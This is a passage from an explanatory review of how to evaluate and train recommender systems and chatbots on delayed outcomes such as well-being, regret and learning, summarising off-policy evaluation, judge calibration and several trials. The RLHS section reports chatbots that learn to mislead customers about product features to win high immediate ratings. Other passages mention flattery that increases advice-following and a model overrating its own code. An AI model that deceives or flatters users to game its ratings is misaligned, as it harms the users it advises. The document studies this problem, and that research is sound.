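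If the algorithm had waited for the four-month survey, the first answers would have arrived in June, with about 60% of the intake period left to use them, compared with about 86% for the six-week survey. A different early signal might have helped. The cash led refugees to apply for more jobs, so a question about applications might have been a better guide than employment itself, but this experiment can't settle that. The algorithm never stopped using any option, so the researchers still had comparison groups for measuring the later effect.

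### When to adapt between survey waves

A company that surveys people in waves can use the results of one wave to decide which versions the next group gets. The benefit depends on how much the versions really differ. Let τ be the spread of their true effects, in standard deviations of the outcome, and *n* the number of answers per version. Noise increases the spread of the measured averages to √(τ² + 1/*n*), and only a share τ²/(τ² + 1/*n*) of the leader's apparent advantage is real, on average. If the effects and the noise both follow bell curves, picking the leader after one wave therefore captures

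τ / √(τ² + 1/*n*)

of the gain that the company would get from knowing the best version for certain.

| Spread of true effects | 200 answers per version | 2,000 answers | 20,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 SD | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.10 SD | 82% | 98% | over 99% |
| 0.03 SD | 39% | 80% | 97% |
| 0.01 SD | 14% | 41% | 82% |

If all the versions cost the same, choosing one using noisy data is better, on average, than making no choice. But 39% of a gain of a few hundredths of a standard deviation is very little, and may not justify the extra complexity. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge detected no clear differences among its five rankers, so there would have been little basis for moving people to the leading one halfway through.

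In a one-year project with three-month surveys and a new group each quarter, results from earlier groups can help at most three of the four groups. With six-month surveys and two groups, they can help only one. If people who join in spring differ from those who join in autumn, the company has to compare versions within each group, or it may mistake a change in its users for an effect of the feed.

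The choice also depends on how many people will use the final policy. In the charity simulations based on the pilot, Thompson sampling improved outcomes for the 1,500 participants by 1.1 to 1.4 points each but made the final policy 0.02 to 0.04 points worse. The total loss would exceed the total gain once between 54,000 and 81,000 people had used the policy. These thresholds depend on a small difference between methods, but a platform with millions of users would far exceed them. It would do better to keep assigning a fair share of people to every plausible version and to use early results mainly to stop versions that are clearly doing harm.

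However, most of the people a clinic or job programme will ever help may be in the trial. Their outcomes then matter more than a slightly better rule at the end, so it makes sense to move them to the leading option sooner.

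## Can a new policy be judged from data collected under an old one?

A bandit learns about a version only by giving it to people and waiting for their answers. A company that has already run survey trials can try a quicker method, *off-policy evaluation*, which uses records of what an old policy chose and what people later reported to estimate how a new policy would have done.

### Three estimates from one table

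Suppose a company has two versions of a chatbot. One coaches users by asking them questions, and the other answers directly. The old policy picked versions at random, giving students a 20% chance of coaching and workers an 80% chance. Three months later the company asked all 1,000 users whether the chatbot had helped.

| | Got coaching | Said yes | Got direct answers | Said yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
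| 500 students | 100 | 70 (70%) | 400 | 200 (50%) |
| 500 workers | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |

Overall, 49% said yes. The company now wants to know what would happen if every student got coaching and every worker got direct answers. Only 200 of the 1,000 users happened to get the version this new policy would give them.

Write *x* for the type of user, *a* for the version, *r* for the answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), and π₀(*a*|*x*) and π₁(*a*|*x*) for the probabilities that the old and new policies choose *a* for a user of type *x*. *Inverse propensity scoring* (IPS) counts each answer in proportion to how much more often the new policy would make that choice:

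*V*(IPS) = (1/*n*) Σ [π₁(*a*|*x*) / π₀(*a*|*x*)] *r*.

The ratio in brackets is the *importance weight*. It is 1/0.2 = 5 for the 200 matching users and 0 for everyone else, so the estimate is 5 × (70 + 60) / 1,000, or 65%. Platforms use the same method when they give extra weight to survey answers from people who rarely respond.

The *direct method* fits a model *q̂*(*x*, *a*) that predicts the answer, then averages its predictions for the versions the new policy would choose:

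*V*(direct) = (1/*n*) Σ *q̂*(*x*, π₁(*x*)).

A model with a separate rate for each cell of the table also gives 65%. But if the company's model ignores the type of user, it predicts 46% for coaching (230 of 500) and 52% for direct answers (260 of 500), and the estimate is 49%, no better than the old policy. The prediction for coaching is low because the old policy gave coaching mostly to workers, who did worse with it.

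The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses the matching users to correct them:

*V*(DR) = (1/*n*) Σ { *q̂*(*x*, π₁(*x*)) + [π₁(*a*|*x*) / π₀(*a*|*x*)] (*r* − *q̂*(*x*, *a*)) }.

The crude model predicts that 46 of the 100 matching students and 52 of the 100 matching workers will say yes. In fact, 70 students and 60 workers did, 32 more in total than predicted. Multiplying 32 by 5 and dividing by 1,000 gives a correction of 16 points, which raises the estimate from 49% to 65%.

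The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is still right on average if only the model or only the probabilities are wrong. If the company had recorded the 20% chances as 25%, IPS would give 52%, but the doubly robust estimate with an accurate model would still be 65%. With the wrong probabilities and the inaccurate model together, it would be 61.8%. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) show that the bias is the average product of the two errors, here −16 points × 20%, or −3.2 points.

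They tested the three estimators on nine public classification datasets. For each item, they picked a label at random and revealed only whether it was right. This gave them a log like the company's, but they also knew the true answer. The direct method had by far the largest bias, and the doubly robust estimator's estimates varied less than those from IPS.

This works because the old policy offered coaching at random and the company recorded the probabilities. If staff had instead offered it to the keenest students without recording who was keen, keenness would confound the estimates.

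### When few logged choices match

The estimate becomes erratic when the new policy favours choices that the old one rarely made, because a few people then stand in for everyone. Missing survey answers have the same effect. Takehi, Asami and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward*, point out that an analyst who uses only the observed answers has to divide by the response probability as well as by the old policy's probability. If every user has a chance *p* of a matching choice and a chance *e* of answering, the standard error of IPS for a yes/no question is

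√[(*V*/(*pe*) − *V*²) / *n*].

With 10,000 logged users and a true rate of 65%, the 95% margins of error are:

| Chance of a matching choice | Share who answer | Usable answers | IPS | Doubly robust, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 2,000 | ±3 points | ±2 points |
| 20% | 10% | 200 | ±11 points | ±7 points |
| 1% | 100% | 100 | ±16 points | ±9 points |
| 1% | 10% | 10 | ±50 points | ±29 points |

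Even a perfect model leaves a wide margin of error, because it can't predict the noise in individual answers. Reweighting also requires *overlap*, meaning that the old policy sometimes made each choice the new one makes. If it never made one of those choices, the data has no examples of that choice to reweight. A feed that always shows the highest-scoring video doesn't meet this requirement for any other video.

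Overlap is especially hard to get when one survey answer follows thousands of choices. Suppose that, at each step, the old feed had a 99.9% chance of showing the video that the new feed would show. After 3,000 videos, about 5% of users would have seen exactly what the new feed would have shown them over the three months. After 30,000, the share would be about one in ten trillion. So a company can use these methods to compare whole versions that users stayed on for months, as in the chatbot example, but it can't use them to rebuild a feed video by video.

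*What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) describes recent work that estimates only the effect of small changes to the current policy, such as a slight increase in one continuous setting, because these estimates are much more stable than estimates for large changes. A company could use them to choose which direction to adjust its current policy, but not to predict how a very different feed would do.

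Estimates need a further correction when some survey answers haven't arrived yet. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (2026) studies outcomes such as survival time, which is unknown for people still alive when the data end. It weights the complete records based on the chance that a record would be complete, in addition to the usual weight for the change of policy.

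### Adding early signals

Both problems get easier if the log also contains quick measures, such as early behaviour, for every user. Takehi and colleagues use these to fill in for missing survey answers. Their method predicts each user's answer from the type of user and the system's choice, revises the prediction using early behaviour, and then corrects it with the real answers from the few users who gave them. Using early behaviour reduces the noise without biasing the result, even if it is a poor proxy, because the real answers correct the resulting errors. But like the weighting that platforms apply to item surveys, the method overestimates satisfaction if satisfied users answer more often than similar dissatisfied ones.

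Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, use early signals to deal with poor overlap. They split the expected long-run outcome into a part that the early signals *s* predict and a remainder that depends on the choice itself:

*q*(*x*, *a*, *s*) = *g*(*x*, *s*) + *h*(*x*, *a*, *s*).

A surrogate index assumes that *h* is zero. Saito and colleagues instead estimate it with a model, *ĥ*, and handle the rest by reweighting:

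*V*(LOPE) = (1/*n*) Σ { [π₁(*s*|*x*) / π₀(*s*|*x*)] (*r* − *ĥ*(*x*, *a*, *s*)) + *ĥ*(*x*, π₁) }.

The weight now compares how often each policy leads to a given early signal, rather than how often it makes a given choice. Two policies may show almost entirely different videos and still produce similar patterns of clicks and sleep, so these weights are less extreme.

In the earlier example, a new feed raises the share of good sleepers from 50% to 60% but also shows fewer posts from friends, which lowers satisfaction by 3 points however well people sleep. Good sleepers in the old data get a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and the others get 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. With *ĥ* set to zero, the estimate is 52% satisfied, the same as the surrogate index. If the old feed also sometimes showed fewer posts from friends, the model can be fitted by comparing people who slept equally well. It then includes the 3-point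 loss, and the estimate falls to 49%, which is correct.

The estimate is unbiased if the surrogacy assumption holds, or if *ĥ* gets the differences between choices right among people with the same early signals. Learning a 3-point difference would still take thousands of survey answers. If the old feed never cut friends' posts, the model's prediction of what happens when they are cut would be a guess.

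Saito and colleagues tested the method on a music streaming service, where about four million users each got one of three recommendation policies for three weeks in May 2023. The early signals were streams, clicks, likes and dislikes on day 7, and the "long-term" outcome was streams on day 21. The new method's mean squared error was modestly lower than that of the doubly robust estimator (by 8% to 13%) and the surrogate index (by 10% to 16%). But in simulations where early signals missed much of the effect, its squared error was 71% lower than the surrogate index's at the largest sample size. The streaming service also logged the outcome for every user, and three weeks is short compared with the delays that make surveys a problem.

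### Checking a proxy before learning from it

These methods estimate how much of some reward a policy would collect. If the reward is a proxy that can be measured quickly, even a perfectly accurate estimate can lead to choosing a harmful policy. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) propose a series of checks for this situation in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*. They work at Thumbtack, an online marketplace, and their example is a system that chooses which notification to send to each user. The purchase or booking that matters may come weeks after the notification.

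Their *alignment* check tests whether options with a higher average proxy also have a higher average outcome. This is the trial-level association from medicine, with options in place of treatments, and a simulation shows how far it can differ from the correlation across people. The options' true success rates ran from 10% to 30%, and the researchers inflated the proxy most for the worst option. Across people, the proxy and the outcome still had a +0.77 correlation, because anyone who succeeded got a higher proxy score. Across options, the correlation was −1.0, so the proxy ranked them in exactly the wrong order. A policy that maximized the proxy would pick the 10% option, which has half the success rate of choosing at random (20%) and a third of the best option's (30%).

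The simulation was designed to produce the surrogate paradox known from medicine. Its most useful part is probably the control, in which the researchers inflated the proxy most for the *best* option. The correlation across people was +0.80, almost the same as before, but maximizing the proxy now found the best option. A company that looked only at correlations across people couldn't have told the two cases apart.

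The alignment check can fail. Lee and colleagues also used public data on forests. The task was to name the type of tree cover, and the proxy was a classifier's confidence. They trained the classifier with increasing extra weight on rare types, a common fix for unbalanced data. At the middle setting, choosing the type with the highest confidence was already 27% less accurate than always naming the most common type. The correlation across types was still +0.21, so the check would have missed the problem. The correlation turned negative only at the next setting.

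The *learnability* check tests whether a system could find the best option from the proxy, and how quickly. In another simulation, two rewards favoured the same option, but the system saw one every time and the other only 10% of the time. When the system learned from all the data at once, both rewards led to the same policy. When the researchers replayed the log step by step, as if the system were learning live, the policy trained on the frequent reward was up to 50 percentage points ahead early on. A single estimate of each reward's value would not have shown this gap. Rare survey answers have the same disadvantage as the less frequent reward, even if they point to the right policy.

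The protocol also gives a reason not to trust narrow confidence intervals. On real click data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site, the direct method's interval was about 20 times narrower than those from IPS and similar methods, but only the wider intervals contained the true value. A model that makes the same error for everyone can still give very consistent estimates, which produce a narrow interval.

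Thumbtack's system used a same-day signal as its reward. The signal predicted purchases or bookings across users, but across the five messages its correlation with them was about −0.8. With only five messages, an unrelated proxy would produce a correlation of −0.8 or lower about one time in fifteen, so this is a reason for suspicion, not proof. In a later test, a one-day reward again favoured messages that did no better than average, or worse, after 25 days. But the new system produced no overall business gain, which the researchers attribute to messages that barely differed. They also never compared the old and new rewards in a randomized trial.

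The alignment check would be much harder to run for well-being, because it needs enough survey answers on each option to put the options in order. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge didn't have enough answers to do this for its five rankers.

### Scoring a chatbot's answers with a cheap judge

Chatbots are a special case because a company can generate a new policy's answers to old questions without showing them to anyone. But it lacks a good way to score them. The usual solution is to have another language model judge them, which is cheap but can be biased, for example towards long answers.

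Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, combine a cheap judge with a small number of expensive labels. They proceed in four steps:

1. Generate the new policy's answers and have the cheap judge score all of them.
2. Get expensive labels for a small share of the old policy's answers.
3. Fit a curve that converts the cheap score into the expected expensive one, allowing for the length of the answer.
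4. Before trusting the curve for a new policy, get expensive labels for 50 to 200 of that policy's answers and check whether the curve's errors average out to zero.

The conversion in step 3 works like a surrogate index. To get valid confidence intervals, the researchers add the average error on the labelled answers to the average prediction. This correction is closely related to prediction-powered inference.

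The test used 4,961 questions that people had asked on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing language models. Five policies answered every question: a standard version of Meta's Llama 3.3 model, an identical copy, a larger Llama model, the standard model with a different instruction, and a version with instructions to confuse and mislead the user. The cheap judge was GPT-4.1 nano, and the expensive labels were scores from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much.

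| Method | Pairs of policies in the right order |
|---|---|
| New answers, calibrated judge | 94% |
| New answers, uncalibrated judge | 91% |
| Old answers, reweighted (self-normalized IPS) | 38% |
| Old answers, reweighted with smoothed weights | 47% |

These figures are averages over many sample sizes and numbers of labels. With about 5,000 questions and expensive labels for 5% of the old policy's answers, the calibrated judge got 99% of pairs right. Four of the ten pairs included the deliberately unhelpful version, which should have been easy to rank.

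Calibration therefore improved the ranking only slightly, but it cut the typical error in the scores by 72%. The share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true score rose from 0% to about 95%.

### Why reweighting old text fails

Self-normalized IPS, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by *n*, did worse than chance. A written answer involves hundreds of small choices, so it has the same problem as a three-month stream of videos. Its importance weight is the product of a ratio for every word or part of a word, and after a few hundred of these ratios, a handful of answers carry nearly all the weight. For the three policies that differed from the old one in the model or its instructions, including the unhelpful one, the 4,961 logged answers were equivalent to only about 20 to 35 equally weighted ones.

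Smoothing the weights raised that figure to more than 80% of the full sample, but the ranking stayed close to chance. The old model had rarely written the kind of answer the new ones typically give, and reweighting can't supply the missing answers. The model probabilities that Landesberg and Narayan got from their provider were also unreliable, since even the identical copy lost three quarters of its effective sample. But even with exact probabilities and moderate changes of policy, a simulation found that the share of old text that resembled the new policy's fell from over 80% for strings of 25 units to under 1% for strings of 400.

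Poor overlap also removed the advantage of the doubly robust estimator. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) had reported that the estimator improved on existing methods in all its comparisons. Here, combining new answers with reweighted old ones got 94.1% of pairs right, compared with 94.4% for new answers alone.

Reweighting is more workable when a chatbot's policy covers only a few distinct choices. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) looked only at which tool a health chatbot used, if any, and whether its reply was concise or detailed. This gave them eight combinations to compare, far fewer than the number of possible replies. Always using a tool scored best on the study's combined measure, but it appeared to make one type of user much less satisfied. The data came from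 seven students who gave 280 ratings, so each type could be one or two people, and the study mostly shows that the calculation is possible.

### What the audit can detect

The curve passed the audit for the identical copy, the larger model and the different instruction. It failed for the unhelpful version, whose scores it overestimated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a curve fails, Landesberg and Narayan recommend fitting a new one or declining to report a score. They put the unhelpful version's corrected score at about 0.48, compared with about 0.75 for the others. Adding the 0.31 back gives 0.79, which would have ranked it first. This contradicts their report that the error didn't affect the ranking.

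An average error of zero can also hide errors that cancel out, for example if the judge is too generous to answers for beginners and too harsh on answers for experts. The audit would have to measure the error for each group separately to find that.

The larger limitation is that no person rated anything in the main experiment. The expensive label came from GPT-5, which got the same instructions as the cheap judge. The experiment therefore tests whether the statistics can recover one model's scores from another's, not whether either model's scores predict what users would say, let alone how they would be doing three months later. Landesberg and Narayan state that they assume the expensive label reflects what people value. A smaller experiment on programming problems did use an objective outcome, whether the code passed its tests, but that outcome is known within seconds. The audit failed there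 for a model that judged its own code and overrated it by 6.5 percentage points.

A company could replace GPT-5's scores with outcome surveys, but the audit would become slow and expensive again. By the same reasoning as for a trial, 200 labels can reliably detect an average error of about 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting an error of 0.03 SD, as large as the whole effect the company might hope for, would take about 8,700 answers from people who had used the new policy for three months.

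## Can language models be trained on what users think after the consequences?

The cheap judges in the previous section predicted how another model would evaluate an answer. Most chatbot training starts from people's opinions of answers, but developers collect those opinions before anyone has acted on the answers.

Developers use raters' choices between pairs of answers to fit a *reward model*, a second model that gives every answer a score *r*. They set the scores so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

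P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)),

where *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ are the two scores. A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. This is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

A rater judging advice on which television to buy or whether to confront a sister has to guess how the advice would turn out. Users who click a thumbs-up right after an answer also have to guess.

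### Showing raters a simulated outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that the rater's guess is especially unreliable because it depends on what the chatbot has just said. A chatbot can earn a higher rating by giving better advice or by making people too optimistic about bad advice, and RLHF rewards both. For example, if a chatbot tells a customer that a television has a feature it lacks, the customer will be pleased with the service until the television arrives without that feature.

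Liang and colleagues express this as a difference between two averages of the expected benefit of what the user goes on to do. The *foresight value* averages over what the user believes after the conversation, which the chatbot can influence. The *hindsight value* averages over outcomes predicted by a model that isn't given the conversation, so the chatbot can affect this score only by changing what the user does.

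Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), puts this into practice in four steps:

1. A user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision.
2. A language model simulates what happens next.
3. The rater sees that outcome and then judges the conversation.
4. Training continues as in ordinary RLHF.

They tried it in three settings: shopping online, picking a restaurant and choosing an online course. In each, the user had one firm requirement and could choose one of three options or none. The chatbot could see each option's price and eight features, some marked as unspecified, while the user had to ask about them. Llama-3.1-70B, a large model from Meta, simulated the users and outcomes and produced the ratings. The chatbots were smaller Llama models, and each setting supplied 10,000 comparisons for training.

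Liang and colleagues defined the user's *true utility* as

- 0 for choosing nothing,
- −1 for choosing an option that fails the requirement, and
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

Suppose two televisions have the 8K resolution a customer needs, one at $1,438 and the other at $1,860. Buying the cheaper one scores 1, buying the more expensive one scores 0.77, and buying a television without 8K scores −1.

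The table shows the shopping results for one of the chatbots, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| When the rater judged the conversation | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the large model | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own smaller model | 0.49 | +0.12 |

As ordinary training went on, satisfaction rose almost to its maximum while utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked what they needed. On average, the customers would have done better by buying nothing. Immediate ratings also rose while utility fell in the restaurant and course settings. Training with simulated outcomes raised utility in both.

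### Two hundred people and a five-minute wait

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of a chatbot on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each participant received a requirement, asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers kept or returned the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

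| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at first ratings would have seen a negligible difference. The gap in utility is about 0.8 SD, more than 25 times the effect on polarization in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. But the participants' requirements were fictional, they spent no money, and the median session lasted under five minutes. They also learned the consequences on the next screen, which made it easy to connect those consequences to the advice.

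Raters also can't penalize harms they never discover. In one simulated conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight said a $950 model was the only one with them, although a $770 model had them too. The customer bought the $950 model and found that it met the requirement, so had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also tested a version in which the rater learned about all the options, but real users rarely find out how the alternatives would have turned out.

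### Does the simulation have to be accurate?

Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation helps, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said. A chatbot gains nothing by deceiving a simulator that hasn't read the conversation. The last row of the first table supports this, since the improvement was only slightly smaller with the weaker simulator.

It was an easy test, though, because the simulator mainly had to work out whether a product had a certain feature, and the shop's product table already contained the answer. A simulator that has to predict how a talk with a sister will go has no such table to draw on.

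Errors that don't depend on the conversation can still depend on the user's decision. Suppose that raising a grievance with a friend improves the friendship 40% of the time and letting it go does so 60% of the time, but the simulator has the two figures reversed. Training will then reward the chatbot for persuading users to raise their grievances, and it will become more persuasive. The chatbot can't influence the simulator's errors, but it can steer users toward decisions the simulator overrates. Averaging over thousands of conversations reduces random errors but not a consistent one like this.

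Liang and colleagues checked the simulated customers against people in ten scenarios with 30 participants each. The model preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. But ten scenarios is a small sample. A model that agreed with the majority in only 74% of scenarios would still match it in all ten about 5% of the time. The check also covered only people's preferences and choices in a shop, not what happens to them afterwards.

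They also prove that ratings get closer to true utility as the rater sees further ahead. If each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, whatever happens after *N* steps can account for at most a share γ^(*N*+1) of the largest possible difference between two policies. For a rater who sees 20 steps ahead, that share is at most 11% when γ = 0.9 and at most 81% when γ = 0.99. The guarantee is weakest for people who care about next year almost as much as about today, and it holds only if the outcomes shown are the real ones.

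A simulated consequence is a forecast, so it is a proxy, like the surrogate index. To trust it for personal advice, developers would need to know that the kinds of advice that do well in simulation also leave real people better off.

### Asking again after a real event

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected users' first and later opinions of chatbot answers in everyday use. Its browser extension, BITE, detects conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on nine topics where people are likely to act on the answer, such as travel, shopping and homework, and asks the user to rate the answer. When the user later opens a Gmail message, such as a hotel confirmation, that is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation, BITE shows the conversation again and asks whether the user would now rate the answer differently.

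Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework. Of the 182, 71 received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first.

| Rating | Rose | Fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

Interviews suggest why some ratings changed. One participant confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. Another asked about a school project, then read several research papers and raised the answer's scores for accuracy and relevance.

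This sample can't establish how much people overrate answers at first. Clarity ratings fell in 29 of the 71 pairs and rose in none, which would be overwhelming evidence if the pairs were independent. But the reported p-value is 0.068, so the test seems to have compared a handful of people rather than 71 separate pairs. That is reasonable, because one harsh rater can account for many of the revisions. Even the result for trust would no longer be statistically significant after a correction for testing five ratings.

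The study also had no comparison group that gave second ratings without a related email. Scores that start near the top of a scale have more room to fall than to rise, and one participant said the repeated questions had made her more critical. A matching email doesn't show that the user followed the advice. The study does show that some people will reconsider an answer days later and sometimes change their minds.

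Gebreegziabher and colleagues didn't train a model on the ratings, but a company could afford to collect enough to try. At BITE's rate of about nine second ratings per person, collecting 10,000 would take roughly 1,100 people two weeks. Paying each person the $40 to $100 that BITE's participants could earn would cost $45,000 to $113,000 in total.

These data would be noisier than the usual comparisons, in which a rater reads two answers side by side. Someone who books a holiday on a model's advice can't tell how it would have gone with different advice, so developers would have to compare ratings from different people with different problems.

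A BITE rating is in effect a delayed item survey. It is tied to a known conversation, so it avoids much of the credit assignment problem. But it relies on users to judge how the answer affected them, and it doesn't measure how they are doing overall.

### Chatbots, loneliness and well-being

Some randomized trials have measured how people were doing weeks later. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by OpenAI and MIT, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. In the fourth week, they measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

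After adjustment for time spent with the chatbot, the differences in loneliness were small. On a four-point scale, loneliness was 0.03 to 0.04 points lower with voice than with text, and 0.03 points higher with personal topics than with a free choice of topic. The adjustment weakens the comparison because the voices led people to talk for longer (5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text). People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end, but they chose how much to use it, and may have used it more because they were lonely. The trial also can't show whether using a chatbot made people more or less lonely, because every group used one. The researchers set up the versions in advance and used the surveys to evaluate them, not to train them.

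*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial run at the UK AI Security Institute, in which 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with health, work or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. The advice chatbot had eight versions, which differed in whether the instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for actionable advice, and whether the chatbot had personal information about the user. About 95% of participants answered a follow-up survey two to three weeks later.

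By then, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of the hobby group. Their well-being was no better than the hobby group's, with a difference of −0.02 on a combined score (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). Such scores usually have a standard deviation near 1, so a benefit of 0.03 SD is still possible, but a large one isn't. The hobby group also talked to a chatbot, so the trial doesn't compare AI advice with no conversation.

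Two simpler measures, mood right after the chat and whether people followed the advice, could have misled developers here. Right after the chat, people who had discussed a problem felt worse than those who had discussed hobbies, by 0.09, but the gap was gone at the follow-up. A chatbot trained on mood at the end of a conversation would learn to avoid people's problems. Following advice happens later and in the real world, but people who had discussed a problem followed more advice than the hobby group and ended up no happier. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice from conversations in which the chatbot flattered them.

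Among the advice chatbots, giving the chatbot personal information raised both the share of people who followed its advice, from 74% to 78%, and well-being at the follow-up, by 0.05. Well-being was still no higher than in the hobby group. The researchers compared different instructions and information given to an existing model, GPT-4o, and didn't train it on the results.

### Tutoring with a later exam

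Trials of AI tutoring have found clearer benefits. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, tested a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. All the students had the same chatbot tutor. Half worked through a fixed sequence of practice problems, and an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half. Among the 770 students analyzed, the second group scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam taken in person without AI.

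The algorithm estimates each student's starting level, highest achievable level and speed of learning. After every problem, a language model judges how many serious attempts the student needed and how good the conversation with the tutor was. The algorithm then updates its estimates, simulates many sequences of problems and gives the student the first problem from the best sequence. Its settings came from data collected in a pilot the previous summer. The final exam was used only to evaluate the algorithm, so this is an example of training on quick signals and checking the result against a slow outcome.

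It probably helped that practice problems measure an early version of the skill the exam tests. Chat logs can't provide a similar early measure of well-being. With 770 students, the margin of error is about ±0.14 SD before adjusting for what they already knew at the start, so the true effect could be much smaller than the estimate. Chung and colleagues equate the gain with as much as six to nine months of schooling, but Chung called that conversion "not a perfect estimate", according to the Star-Telegram.

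*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a shorter experiment in which 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. About half were allowed to use AI and could choose how to use it. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, this group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others (0.28 SD). A week later the gap was 3.9 points (0.21 SD), but that estimate is uncertain in a sample of this size.

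The minority of students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in better essays than the control group on the first day, but a week later, without AI, they had lost that advantage. Students who asked it to explain things kept their gains. The students chose how to use ChatGPT, so the difference may partly reflect differences between the students themselves. Still, rewarding a system for the quality of the first essay would have favoured writing it for them.

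*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a further trial, which compared human tutors with a chatbot that Google had already tuned for good teaching practice. The trial involved 165 pupils at five British schools. Those who had help from the chatbot solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, against 60.7% for those who had only human tutors.

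OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) comes closest to a plan for training models on measured outcomes. The company is building measures that include automatic grading of conversations, tracking of each learner over time and standard tests of abilities such as memory and critical thinking. One stated aim is a "mechanism to improve models based on those outcomes". A study in Estonia is testing the measures on nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months. If the students were randomly assigned in equal numbers to two versions, the study could detect an effect of about 0.04 SD.

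The announcement doesn't describe a model trained on the results, and a model can be improved without training it. The first tool OpenAI lists is rewriting the chatbot's instructions, which is also how its study mode works. In a trial with over 300 college students, those with access to study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group on a microeconomics exam, but not detectably higher in neuroscience. It is unclear whether any developer has already trained a language model on outcomes measured weeks later.

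### Turning follow-ups into rewards

Anderson and colleagues want validated follow-ups to become training signals. They give the example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot about a love interest's mixed signals. Telling her that the other person is probably just busy may be reasonable, and most raters would approve. But repeating that answer for weeks could keep her from facing the situation, and raters who judge each answer separately would not penalize it for that.

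Their most direct proposal is to compare whole conversations and prefer those that led to less regret or more clarity. Developers then don't have to work out which reply made the difference. But people with easier problems will also have fewer regrets, so the comparison is fair only if developers randomly assign users to versions of the chatbot.

A cheaper option is to reward each reply by how much it raises the outcome predicted by the kind of model mentioned in the first section. Anderson and colleagues recommend *potential-based shaping*, which does this without changing which policy is best. Suppose the outcome is 1 if the user has no regrets a month later and 0 if she does. The model predicts 0.5 at the start, 0.4 after the first reply and 0.7 after the second, so the replies earn −0.1 and +0.3. If the user later reports no regrets, the system adds the remaining 0.3. The rewards then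 total 0.5, the real outcome minus the opening prediction.

The predictions in between cancel out, so the chatbot gains nothing overall from replies that merely look good to the prediction model. But if the user never answers the follow-up and the developers stop at the last prediction, the total is 0.7 − 0.5, and the reward is a proxy again.

### Objections from cost, privacy, paternalism and attribution

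Even short trials are expensive. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days, to compare two kinds of personalization with none. At $20 an hour and 26 minutes a session, plus a $4 bonus per person, the sessions cost about $47,000. The trial was designed to detect effects of 0.30 SD, and detecting effects of 0.03 SD would take 100 times as many people. A company wouldn't have to pay its own users to chat, but it would still need them to answer survey questions later.

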